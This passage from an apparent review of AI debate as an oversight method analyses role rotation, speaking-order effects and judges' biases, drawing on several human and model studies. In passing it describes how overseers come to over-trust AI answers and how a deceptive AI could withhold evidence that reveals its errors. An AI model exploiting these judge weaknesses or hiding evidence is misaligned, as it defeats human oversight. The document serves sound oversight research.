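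Rotating functions can make lock-in worse. If Bob criticises an answer in one round and judges it in the next, he judges it while still attached to his criticism. Rotating them between questions is safer, because Bob then criticises the answer to one question and judges the answer to another. When the participants are AI models, the designer can also give each function to a fresh copy.

### What averaging over the roles can correct

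The following numbers are invented to illustrate which errors rotation removes. Suppose that after each debate a judge assigns probability $p$ to the correct answer, and picks that answer if $p$ is above one half. Influences on the judge are easier to add up in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which are zero when $p$ is one half, positive above that and negative below it.

Four things affect the judge:

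- The truth is easier to defend, which adds 0.4.
- One debater is more skilful. This adds 0.8 if that debater has the true answer and subtracts 0.8 if it has the false one.
- The judge favours one speaking position, which adds or subtracts 0.5.
- The judge already believes the false answer, which subtracts 0.9.

A full rotation has four runs, because either debater can defend the true answer and can do so from either position.

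| Who defends the true answer | Speaking position | Log-odds without the contrary belief | Log-odds with it | Judge's probability with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger debater | Favoured | 1.7 | 0.8 | 69% |
| Stronger debater | Not favoured | 0.7 | −0.2 | 45% |
| Weaker debater | Favoured | 0.1 | −0.8 | 31% |
| Weaker debater | Not favoured | −0.9 | −1.8 | 14% |
| Average log-odds | | 0.4 | −0.5 | 38% |

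Without the contrary belief, rotation works as intended. The judge gets one of the four runs wrong, but averaging the log-odds cancels out the effects of skill and speaking order. This leaves only the truth advantage of 0.4, so the judge picks the true answer.

With the contrary belief, the average is 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, so the judge picks the false answer. Rotation makes the result slightly worse on this question. A single run chosen at random would be right one time in four, when the stronger debater has both the true answer and the better position, but the average of all four runs is always wrong. An overseer might also trust the average more than a single run, because three of the four runs agree.

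Rotating roles cancels errors tied to the roles, but not errors tied to a particular answer. A judge who believes the true answer is wrong will be biased against it no matter who defends it or when. The same would apply if the true answer sounded implausible, or if it needed a long explanation and the judge preferred short ones.

Even errors attached to roles cancel completely only if they are equal in both directions. Suppose the stronger debater is especially good at defending falsehoods, so that its skill adds 0.6 when it has the true answer but subtracts 1.0 when it has the false one. The average over the runs is then off by −0.2, and further rotation will not remove this error.

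### Does speaking order matter to the judge?

Order is the easiest role effect to test, but the results are mixed. Kenton and colleagues ran their 2024 debates in both orders and found no significant change in the judges' mean accuracy, though using both orders slightly reduced the variation in results. They generated new debates for the reverse order, so this was not quite an order swap as defined here. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* had shown judges the same debates with the positions exchanged, and recommended doing so because its judges systematically preferred one position.

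The judges in Kenton and colleagues' experiments often had such a preference too, and it was stronger in debates than in the other protocols. Mean accuracy can stay the same despite this, because the preference helps the true answer as often as it hurts it. In the invented example, with only the truth advantage and the speaking order counted, the judge's log-odds are 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 in one order and 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 in the other, so one verdict is right and one is wrong. If each verdict counts separately, accuracy is 50%, the same as the average for a random order.

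Kenton and colleagues conclude that researchers can randomise the position of the answers instead of judging everything twice. That is sensible for an experiment with hundreds of questions, but an overseer deciding about one answer may draw the order that leads to the wrong verdict. The overseer can do better by judging both orders and averaging the log-odds, which in this example gives 0.4 and the right verdict. If the two orders lead to opposite verdicts, the overseer also learns that the arguments themselves have not settled the matter.

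Carro and colleagues found a much larger effect of speaking order in the sequential debates of their 2025 study on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. Each pair of models held 290 debates, two on each question, and took turns to open. If order made no difference, the second speaker should have won about 145. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

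The format also affected how the models ranked. GPT-4o had a higher rating than Gemini 2.0 Flash in simultaneous debates (−35 against −88), but a slightly lower one in sequential debates (−60 against −54).

The study's design allows another explanation besides the obvious advantage of having the last word. In the sequential debates, the first speaker chose its side and the second speaker got the other one. The first speaker often chose the side that seemed likely to please the fictional judge described to it. In about 86% of the sequential debates on average, the real judge picked the same side of a question whoever defended it.

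So the first speaker may often have abandoned the more widely held view to please a fictional judge, leaving it to the second speaker. If the real judge shared that view, the second speaker would win more often even if order had no effect. Having each model open a debate on each question doesn't solve this, because the opener always chooses the sides. The win counts are therefore weaker evidence about speaking order than they appear. Assigning sides at random in sequential debates would separate the effect of speaking order from the effect of the side argued.

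This may also partly explain why Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between sequential and simultaneous debates. Their questions had correct answers, and the experimenters assigned the sides in that comparison. A judge who can check an argument also has less reason to be swayed by whoever spoke last.

### Order in group discussions

The order in which models read each other's solutions can matter a great deal when the models themselves settle the answer. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had groups of models solve reasoning problems independently, then read each other's solutions and answer again. The researchers varied only the order of the solutions. Whether the order was fixed or shuffled made no significant difference to accuracy, but placing the correct solutions last improved it a lot.

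| Model and task | Vote without discussion | Ordinary discussion | Correct solutions last | Most common answer last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, logic | 54.0% | 41.2% | 64.0% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, geometry | 74.0% | 65.2% | 89.6% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, logic | 82.4% | 87.2% | 90.4% | 89.2% |

Nobody can place the correct solutions last without knowing which ones they are, so those gains only show how strong the order effect is. The practical version moves the most common answer towards the end. This improved on ordinary discussion in all three rows, but for the two smaller models it only roughly offset the losses that discussion had caused. For Qwen2.5-3B, voting without any discussion would still have worked better.

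Another experiment used a few questions with 40 correct and 40 incorrect solutions each. When the researchers added one set after the other, the models tended to follow the later set, whether it was correct or not. Adding just 20 solutions from the second set could shift the result by about 50%, despite the 40 opposing solutions before them. Even with all 80 solutions present, the outcome depended on their order. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is easier to overturn a conclusion than to uphold one.

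This seems to conflict with Qian's finding that models rarely change their answers, but a model can be firm about an opinion and still be easily led on a geometry problem. Qian's models were discussing opinions and mostly agreed, while these smaller models were reading a long list of conflicting solutions to problems they often got wrong.

Wu and colleagues also varied what they call "debate order", which made no significant difference. This is the order in which the models discussed the puzzle's characters, not the order in which the models spoke, so the result is not evidence about whether the last speaker has an advantage.

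These groups offer limited evidence about judged debate, because the models were revising their own answers and had no opponent to rebut. They do show that shuffling the speaking order does not eliminate order effects. Shuffling stops the same participant from benefiting every time, but someone still speaks last in each discussion.

### Switching sides in the middle of a debate

Switching sides partway through a debate is the practice that targets lock-in directly, but it has the least evidence behind it. No published experiment appears to isolate its effect on debaters or judges.

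Qian's forced opposition comes closest. A private instruction told one model to oppose a message partway through a discussion. In the natural version of the same discussions, that model had strongly agreed with the message 52.3% of the time, so the instruction often amounted to a change of side. But Qian measured how the other model's position changed, not how switching affected the model that had to do it.

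A proper test would compare three groups of debaters, with the same questions and the same number of speeches. The first group would keep their sides throughout, and the second would switch halfway. In the third, fresh copies would take over the opposite sides halfway. All debaters would privately state a probability for each answer before the debate, at halfway and at the end. If switching reduces lock-in, the debaters who switched should end up closer to their original probabilities than those who didn't. If fresh copies do just as well, there is no need to make one debater argue both sides.

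Preparing a case was enough to change human debaters' beliefs, which gives some reason to doubt that switching sides would restore a neutral view. A debater that switches might become attached to the new side instead, or end up undecided about a question it originally had right.

Switching also makes it harder to reward the debaters. Suppose Alice defends A for the first half and B for the second, and wins if the judge chooses B. She gains by defending A badly at the start, since she will have to answer her own arguments later. If the reward depends on both halves equally, a single verdict for A or B no longer determines who won. The judge would have to score each half separately, and might find it hard to follow two speakers who both contradict themselves.

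### What rotation costs

Exchanging the answers doubles the number of debates. In a simultaneous debate, swapping the order as well needs no more debates but doubles the number of judgments. Carro and colleagues did both for six pairs of models and 145 questions, which required 1,740 debates and 3,480 judgments.

A judge can't sensibly read the speeches of a sequential debate in reverse order, because the second speech may answer the first. Carro and colleagues therefore reran their sequential debates with the other model speaking first. Each rerun contains different arguments, so a different verdict may come from the arguments as well as the order. Separating the two effects would take several reruns.

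Rotation is even more expensive with human judges. A person who has read a debate remembers it, so someone else, who may have different opinions, has to judge it in the other order. An overseer with a fixed budget for human judgments may learn more by having each debate judged once, in a random order, and spending the savings on more questions.

Rules can deal with some order effects with less effort. In American policy debate, a competitive format for schools and universities, the side that speaks first also speaks last, but neither side may introduce new arguments in the closing speeches, so the last speaker can't raise one that the other side has no chance to answer. In an AI debate, the judge would have to recognise new arguments and ignore them, which may be hard.

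### The case for fitting roles to models

Rotating roles averages out differences between debaters. But if one model is a better critic and another a better proposer, it may make more sense to give each the role it plays best. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that studied the order of solutions, tested this in *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* with a method called Meta-Debate.

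Before the main debate on a question, every model writes a trial response for every role. All the models then score the responses from 1 to 5, and the model with the highest average score for each role gets that role. One model may win several roles. In one example, a model trying out for the negative side agreed with the affirmative's wrong answer, so it scored 2 and lost the role to a model that disagreed.

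The researchers tested Claude 3.5, Nova Premier and Pixtral Large on 448 graduate-level science questions, using two debate systems. In one, an affirmative side and a negative side argue before a moderator. In the other, each of the three roles is a different method of reasoning.

| Who fills the roles | Affirmative, negative and moderator | Three reasoning methods |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in every role | 54.24% | 58.93% |
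| Random assignments (three tried) | 50.67% to 55.58% | 53.57% to 60.27% |
| Roles fitted to each question | 59.15% | 66.29% |

Fitting models to roles beat the best single model by about five and seven percentage points, and the best random assignment by about four and six. How well a model answered questions alone did not reliably predict how well it would fill the roles. On a set of questions about photographs, Pixtral scored 70.3% alone and Claude 63.6%, but when each played all three roles in the first system, Pixtral scored 62.2% and Claude 63.4%.

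Some of the gain may have little to do with roles, because the scoring criteria include whether a response reaches the right answer. The models are therefore partly voting on the question before the debate starts. The selection also takes a lot of computation. With three models and three roles, the models write nine trial responses, and each model then scores the candidates for each role.

Fitting roles in this way is meant for solving problems, and an overseer could not copy it unchanged, because the models choose the moderator themselves and the same model can be both a debater and the moderator. In a protocol meant to keep strong models honest, the debaters should have no say in who judges them. An overseer could still use trial responses to choose the debaters, as long as the judge stays outside the selection.

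Even then, a permanent specialist can distort the verdicts. Suppose the stronger debater in the invented example is always the critic, and ignore speaking order and the judge's belief. When the proposer's answer is wrong, the critic is defending the truth, so the log-odds of the true verdict are 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 and the judge correctly rejects the answer. When the proposer's answer is right, the log-odds are 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the judge wrongly rejects it. An overseer who wants a specialist critic therefore has to check how often it talks the judge out of right answers, and may need to give the proposer a model of similar strength.

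## When the judge already knows the AI's answer

Rotating roles does not help when a judge favours one answer regardless of who defends it. The AI's own answer can bias a judge this way. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a person overseeing an AI in everyday use is often deciding whether to accept one model's answer, and so begins by reading it. Recchia and colleagues add that an answer can sway even a judge who has only guessed what it is. For example, someone checking whether a model is safe can be fairly sure that the model would claim to be safe.

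### Confirmation bias and its neighbours

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, interpret, favour and remember information in ways that support what one already believes. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of people using AI to diagnose their own symptoms, divides it into biased search, interpretation and memory, as the psychologist Raymond Nickerson did. Nickerson considered the bias mostly unintentional.

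*CogBias* (2026) describes a form of biased search called positive test strategy, in which people test only cases where their hypothesis predicts success. The classic example is Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle, in which the player is told that 2, 4, 6 fits a hidden rule and proposes other triples to discover it. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and hear that it fits, but it fits because the real rule is any three increasing numbers. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, because it fits the real rule but not the suspected one.

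A question from Recchia and colleagues' main study shows how the same thing can happen to someone checking an AI. Participants had to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban, an invented language. The two options differed in one word, *klaku* in A and *krixa* in B. GPT-4 chose A, explaining that *klaku* means "cry" and *krixa* means "scream". It also explained that the opening words mean "At the funeral, I".

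A participant who knows no Lojban, but knows that the model gets about 75% of such questions right, can reasonably give A a 75% chance. This is rational deference. The participant then looks up the opening words and finds that the model translated them correctly. Both options begin with those words, so the finding shows at most that the model knows some Lojban, and confidence in A should barely change. A participant who reads this nearly neutral evidence as support for A shows confirmation bias. For example, treating the finding as twice as likely if A is right raises the odds on A from 3:1 to 6:1, which is a probability of 86%.

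Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's output is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. It might lead the participant to skip the dictionary. Confirmation bias can protect any belief, whatever its source, but the two biases overlap once the participant has adopted the machine's answer.

Anchoring occurs when a starting value pulls a later estimate toward it, even if the person has no reason to trust that value. A participant who had just seen the number 90 might give A a higher probability than one who had seen 60, even if both knew the numbers were random. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer argue that this happens because an anchor makes knowledge consistent with it easier to recall.

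All of these push the judge towards the AI's answer, so we can't tell from the verdict alone which one influenced the judge. We can tell when contrary evidence turns up, because a judge who was only deferring to the AI will change sides if the evidence is good enough.

### Answering what they knew and deferring on the rest

An influential early experiment suggested that people could oversee a model just by talking to it. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered difficult multiple-choice questions with the help of an unreliable AI assistant. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, people scored 57% alone and 75% with the assistant, while the model's best score alone was 66%. On QuALITY, which asks about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed, the scores were 49%, 77% and 67%.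 Each task's results come from only four people, after the researchers excluded one unusually strong performer.

Bowman and colleagues described several strategies that participants found useful, such as cross-examining the assistant. Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and found that, on MMLU, longer conversations tended to end in wrong answers. Participants took an average of 4.5 turns when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they didn't. In a replication with a stronger model, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8. In the original experiment, participants were most accurate when they didn't consult the assistant at all.

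Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. A rough calculation shows that this could be enough. If people know 43% of the answers and guess among four options on the others, they score 57%, as they did alone. If they instead accept the model's answer whenever they don't know, and the model is right on 57% of those questions (its score when asked directly), the total is

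$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.57 \approx 0.75.$$

This matches the observed 75% without anyone catching an error by the model. The calculation assumes that people know exactly which answers they know, and that the model does no worse on the questions they find hard. It shows that the strategy could explain the result, not that people used it.

The link between long conversations and wrong answers is also weak evidence, since hard questions would produce both. The explanation also doesn't work for QuALITY, where participants couldn't know the answers in advance and conversation length made no difference. They used the assistant to find passages they could check, which is closer to real oversight. But if the MMLU gain did come from deference, it will shrink as models learn what only people used to know.

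### Talking to the model, with and without both arguments

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions that few participants would be able to answer unaided. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. Participants could question GPT-3.5 freely but could not search the web. They knew that the model was usually right. In the researchers' earlier test, it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Half of the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, which amounts to a debate with one turn per side.

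Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model. Afterwards, those who had only talked to it were right 69% of the time, significantly less than the model's own 75%. Those who had also read both arguments were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the model. The planned test found no significant improvement in accuracy from reading the arguments.

In the extended version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues report that participants who had read the arguments were significantly more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. They also moved less towards the model's answer overall. The odds they gave it typically tripled during the conversation, compared with a fivefold rise in the other group. The researchers had not planned the accuracy comparison, and each person faced only one question the model had got wrong, so the result needs repeating.

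The extra doubt also worsened participants' Brier scores, on which lower is better. Those who read both arguments scored 0.376, compared with 0.329 for those who didn't. Recchia and colleagues explain that the second group confidently deferred to a model that was usually right.

Across both groups, participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of the 72, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 12, participants made a mistake, broke the rules, already knew the answer or learned nothing useful from the model. In the other 40, they got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. Questioning therefore exposed about one in five of the model's errors, and it would probably expose fewer if a model were wrong but consistent.

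### What twenty minutes of research did

For the main study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and access to the web. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants estimated how likely each option was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave their final estimates. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time, and it was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Half of the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up to check its answer.

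At 20 minutes a question, the participants did roughly 1,700 hours of research in total. Their accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them, a difference that was not significant. They would have scored 75% by accepting every answer from the model.

Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people who did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73% too, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 for participants who saw the answers but no suggestions. The two best scored 90% and 88%, which beat all 106 people in the main study, and the two worst scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the answers may have pulled everyone's scores towards the model's own accuracy, which would explain the difference in spread, but ten people are too few to be sure.

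The most worrying result is that, on the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, participants' confidence in its answer rose when they read it, and on average rose again after they researched the question.

### Why finding nothing felt like confirmation

Participants' explanations suggest how this happened. Many found nothing that contradicted the AI and took this as a sign that it was right. One, who had used all the suggestions, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Another checked whether each finding agreed with the AI's answer, reasoning that any mismatch might mean the answer was wrong.

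Finding no contradiction is evidence for an answer, but how strong it is depends on how likely the search was to find one. If an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and a search would expose a wrong answer with probability $d$ and never contradict a right one, then after a search that finds nothing the probability is

$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25(1-d)}.$$

A specialist who would catch 80% of errors can raise the probability to 94%, but a novice who would catch 20% should raise it to only 79%.

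The same example shows why the rise in confidence is a bad sign. On four out of five wrong answers, the novice finds nothing, and their confidence rises to 79%. On the fifth, they find the contradiction, and their confidence drops to zero. Their average confidence in the wrong answers therefore falls from 75% to 63%. A judge who weighs evidence correctly will, on average, lose confidence in wrong answers even if most searches fail. Recchia and colleagues' participants gained confidence instead, so they must have given too much weight to what they found, or to finding nothing.

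One participant's explanation instead fits reasonable deference to the AI. This person could not follow the legal material and leaned towards the AI's answer because the AI was right more often than not.

### Were the judges biased or just misled?

Something in the AI's answers or the research helped the participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Between their first and last estimates, the odds they gave to the AI's answer grew by a factor about twice as large when it was right as when it was wrong. But this help was not enough to outweigh the right answers they rejected.

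The suggestions were also not very helpful. Legal, medical and language experts reviewed those for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong and judged that only 39% were likely to steer a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the share was 55%. In the Lojban example, two of the six suggestions were about words that appeared in both options. Compared with participants who received no suggestions, those who did moved less towards the model's answer when it was right and just as far when it was wrong.

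Motivation may have influenced the effect of the suggestions. In the first of two waves of participants, those who received suggestions did slightly but significantly worse than those who did not (72% against 74%). The gap disappeared in the second wave, when participants could earn $15 for each correct answer and had longer to research, but confidence in wrong answers still rose.

Showing that confirmation bias caused the rise is harder. The model may have failed on the questions where the most accessible sources are misleading, and those sources would mislead an unbiased novice too. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a large group to research the same questions without seeing the AI's answer, and would then compare how often each group chose the wrong option.

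Confidence ratings also can't show whether people searched badly or misread what they found. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) similarly distinguishes between language models' bias in choosing evidence and their bias in judging it. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) measured the two steps separately. They had AI agents answer questions about invented worlds by searching small collections of documents, sometimes after a user had suggested a wrong answer.

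The wrong suggestion cut accuracy by 15 to 43.5 percentage points in six of the nine models that could be compared, and had no detected effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Luna lost the most accuracy, mainly because it searched badly. The share of its runs that found any contrary evidence fell by 55.5 points. MiniMax M2.5 found contrary evidence almost as often as it did without the suggestion but still lost 21.5 points of accuracy, so its errors came later, in what it opened or concluded. Telling agents to look for contrary evidence sometimes led them to open more of it but become less accurate. An overseer therefore has to test the particular model they want to use as a judge, and cannot assume that more searching will remove the bias.

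### Hiding the answer from the judge

One remedy is to keep the judge from learning which answer the model favours. Some of Bowman and colleagues' participants did something similar by asking the assistant for facts and definitions before asking about the whole question. One said this helped them avoid "believing false answers the assistant could have provided".

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, tested how much of an AI fact-checker's work to show people who were checking sentences written by the company's Gemini models. The fact-checker had searched the web, chosen quotations, reasoned about them and given a verdict. Different groups, averaging about 72 people each, saw different parts of this work. The results below are for 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure and only 60.5% accurate.

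| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Full cases for both verdicts | no significant change | no significant change | 64.9% |

The 45% can be calculated from the other figures in its row. Quotations without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped even more when the AI was right, but hurt so much when it was wrong that the overall gain over no help was not significant. Offering a bonus for accuracy did not reduce this over-reliance on the AI.

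The two-sided display worked like a debate with one turn per side. It prevented over-reliance but didn't help people when the AI was right, perhaps because they ignored it. It was twice as long as any other display, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) also found that people missed errors when the supporting information recommended a decision. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who trusted the AI more followed its advice more and used the underlying evidence less.

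Showing only evidence has limits, however. In a later round, when Jain and colleagues' participants had more practice, the quotations no longer helped. The AI also chose which quotations to show. An honest AI that made a mistake may include quotations that reveal it, but a deceptive one could leave those out, and hiding its verdict would then not help the judge.

How easily a debate can hide which answer the model gave depends on its format. If two debaters defend rival answers, the organisers can label the answers A and B at random. If a critic attacks a single proposal, the judge has to know which answer is under review. The organisers could add a plausible rival answer, but the judge might still guess which one came from the model.

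Hiding the model's answer also withholds evidence from the judge, since the model's track record indicates how likely it is to be right. The overseer can still use that evidence by comparing the two answers after the judge has decided. Suppose a model is right on 75% of two-option questions, a judge who doesn't know its answers is right on 70%, and their errors are unrelated. On average, they will agree on 60 questions out of 100, and the shared answer will be right 87.5% of the time. The 40 disagreements will include 17.5 of the model's 25 errors, so the overseer knows where to look more closely. If the judge had seen the model's answers and gone along with them, there would be few disagreements to investigate.

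### Asking people to consider the opposite

If the judge has to know the answer, the alternative is to change how the judge thinks about it. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) argued that several biases come from failing to consider possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. They ran two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and one on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. Telling participants to consider the opposite reduced bias more than asking them to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and so did giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable.

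Unlike a general appeal to fairness, considering the opposite gives people something specific to do. People who think they are already being fair have no reason to change when asked to be fair. In the Lojban example, the participant would ask what they'd expect to find if B were right, and then look up *krixa* instead of the opening words. Mussweiler and colleagues found that a similar exercise reduces anchoring. Experts who listed reasons why a suggested value might be wrong were less influenced by it.

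Recchia and colleagues included the arguments for both answers in their first experiment because of this research. The results are broadly consistent with it, since people who read the arguments moved less towards the model's answer and caught more of its errors. But a machine wrote those arguments, while Mussweiler and colleagues' experts produced their own. Someone who knows nothing about surgery or Lojban may be unable to think of objections, and would then need a red side to supply them.

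Considering the opposite also weakens true beliefs. When the AI is right three times out of four, an exercise that makes judges equally doubtful of every answer will do more harm than good. The exercise helps only if the doubt leads judges to a check that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

### Testing protocols on judges who trust the model

Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing oversight protocols with open consultancy, where the adviser picks its own answer. Judges facing an open consultant that is usually right are likely to trust it in the way that real overseers will trust AI advisers. When they wrote their paper, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published protocol that had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as the adviser. Elasky and colleagues have since beaten it with some pairs of models, but their judges were AIs.

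Recchia and colleagues also suggest showing judges the model's usual answer before the protocol begins. This would test whether a debate can undo a judge's existing leaning, not only whether it informs a neutral judge.

Nobody has yet run that test with a full debate and human judges. Recchia and colleagues tried only a single argument per side and a list of research suggestions, and they caution that their results may not apply to stronger protocols. Human judges became more accurate after Carro and colleagues' three-turn debates, but those judges had not seen an AI's answer beforehand. In a debate with several turns, the red side could point out that a fact the judge has just confirmed fits both answers. Neither the suggestions nor a single round of arguments could do this.

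## When the judge already holds a belief about the subject

A judge may have an opinion on a question before any AI answers it. Someone who distrusts vaccines, for example, brings that distrust to a debate about vaccine side effects. Neither hiding the AI's answer nor swapping the debaters' roles removes it. A debate also presents a case for each side, so this judge will always find one that fits what they already believe.

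### A strong prior and a biased reading of the evidence

A prior is a belief someone holds before seeing the evidence. It can lead to a wrong verdict in two different ways.

Suppose a judge is 90% sure that a claim is false when it is actually true. The odds against the claim are 9 to 1. In the debate, the honest side presents evidence that is eight times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. The dishonest side's evidence is weaker and favours falsehood by two to one. Together, the two cases favour the truth by 8/2 = 4 to 1. A judge who weighs them correctly multiplies the odds for the claim by four:

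$$\frac{1}{9} \times 4 = \frac{4}{9},$$

which is a probability of 4/13, or 31%. The verdict is still wrong, but the judge has made no mistake with the evidence.

A second judge starts with the same belief but shows confirmation bias, reading the evidence in a way that protects that belief. This judge treats the honest side's evidence as favouring the claim by only two to one, and the dishonest side's as counting against it by four to one. Together, these readings halve the odds for the claim, leaving them at 1 to 18.

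| Probability the judge gives the true claim | Before | After one debate | After a second, independent debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prior, fair weighing | 10% | 31% | 64% |
| Strong prior, biased weighing | 10% | 5% | 3% |

After one debate, the fair judge and the biased judge both give the wrong verdict, so we can't distinguish them by accuracy alone and have to look at which way their beliefs move, averaged over many questions. More evidence eventually corrects the fair judge's verdict but makes the biased judge worse.

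Real cases are less clear-cut. A milder bias may only slow a judge down. A fair judge who can't check a debater's sources also has some reason to trust the debater less for making a claim that seems very unlikely, and this can look like bias.

### Claims about COVID-19 and climate change

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues studied people judging claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which many people hold strong opinions. Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, by 4 to 10 percentage points across the two subjects. The advantage was 15.2 points among judges with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19, but only 4.7 points among sceptics.

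For the COVID-19 experiment, Rahman and colleagues selected 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. From 650 candidates, they recruited 34 judges whose views on the pandemic matched the scientific consensus and 34 who were sceptics. In debate, two copies of GPT-4o with reference sources argued for and against a claim over three rounds, and the judge could question them. In consultancy, one copy argued for a side chosen at random. Before and after each session, judges said whether they thought the claim was true and how confident they were. The analysis covers 448 sessions of each kind.

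| Judges | Debate: accuracy before and after | Consultancy: accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

After debates, accuracy rose by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. A single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate, so the 15.2-point gap between 71.1% and 55.9% does not show that debate works better on people with mainstream views.

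One possible reason is that the sceptics were harder to mislead. When the judge was right and the adviser was wrong, mainstream judges gave up their answer about 60% of the time, compared with 39% for sceptics. When the judge was wrong and the adviser was right, the two groups switched at similar rates, 78% for mainstream judges and 72% for sceptics. These figures are rough because each comes from between 40 and 76 sessions.

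Neither the sceptics' 4.7-point advantage (p = 0.2) nor the difference between the groups in how much debate improved on consultancy (p = 0.13) was statistically significant. The experiment therefore supports an overall advantage for debate on COVID-19 claims, but not a firm conclusion about which group gains more.

The study is also a milder test of prior beliefs than it first appears. Sceptics were almost as accurate as mainstream judges before the debates, so their general views about the pandemic had little effect on their answers to these particular claims. One of the paper's examples is the true claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks, which someone who doubts that masks work could readily accept.

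A judge's confidence in their first answer is a better measure of how strong their prior belief was. After debates, judges corrected 61.5% of the wrong answers they had given with confidence below 40%, 50% of those given with confidence between 40% and 70%, and 33.3% of those given with confidence above 70%. Unbiased judges would show the same pattern, because a stronger prior takes more evidence to overturn.

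Rahman and colleagues also measured which way judges moved, using a score that counts confidence in a right answer as positive and confidence in a wrong one as negative. After debates, the average score rose by 14.6 points for sceptics and 15.3 for mainstream judges, so on average neither group behaved like the biased judge in the example. After consultancy, the sceptics' score rose by 6.9 points, which was not significant, and the mainstream judges' score fell by 12.6.

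### Beliefs about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues (2026) chose subjects on which people were likely to have weaker opinions, such as quantum computers, exoplanets and supersonic aircraft. Participants first chose between a true and a false general statement, for example that humans have, or have not, built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements. One was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The other was that it only funded research and then decided such flights were not viable.

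Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist should find the second statement more plausible. The general and specific answers matched about two thirds of the time, so the general belief had a limited influence on the specific answers.

Each participant then either read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy before answering the specific question again. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

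| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.25%) |
| Right after | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.75%) |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence | 58% → 68% | 57% → 73% |

The debates must have helped people tell the two statements apart, though accuracy would also have risen if they had only made people forget what they believed and guess. The debate group started below 50%, so guessing would have raised its accuracy by almost nine points, more than half of the observed gain. But guessing would also have made about half of the 38 people who were initially right switch to the wrong answer, and only 4 did. Of the 54 who were initially wrong, 19 switched.

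In consultancy, by contrast, about 44% of the people who started out right switched, as did 41% of those who started out wrong. This is roughly what one would expect if many people followed an adviser who was right half the time. People also became much more confident, although their accuracy did not improve.

Of the 45 people in the debate group who held the false general belief, 9 answered the specific question correctly before the debate and 20 (44%) did afterwards, a large improvement but still below chance. Among people with the true general belief, the share answering correctly rose from 62% to 70%. Neither change was significant on its own after correction for multiple tests.

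Carro and colleagues rest the contrast between the protocols on separate before-and-after tests. The rise after debates was significant (p = 0.028) and the small fall after consultancy was not, but this does not establish that one protocol is better than the other. A rough calculation from the counts gives a mixed answer:

- Final accuracy was about 9 points higher after debate, with a 95% interval from about −6 to +24, so chance could explain the difference.
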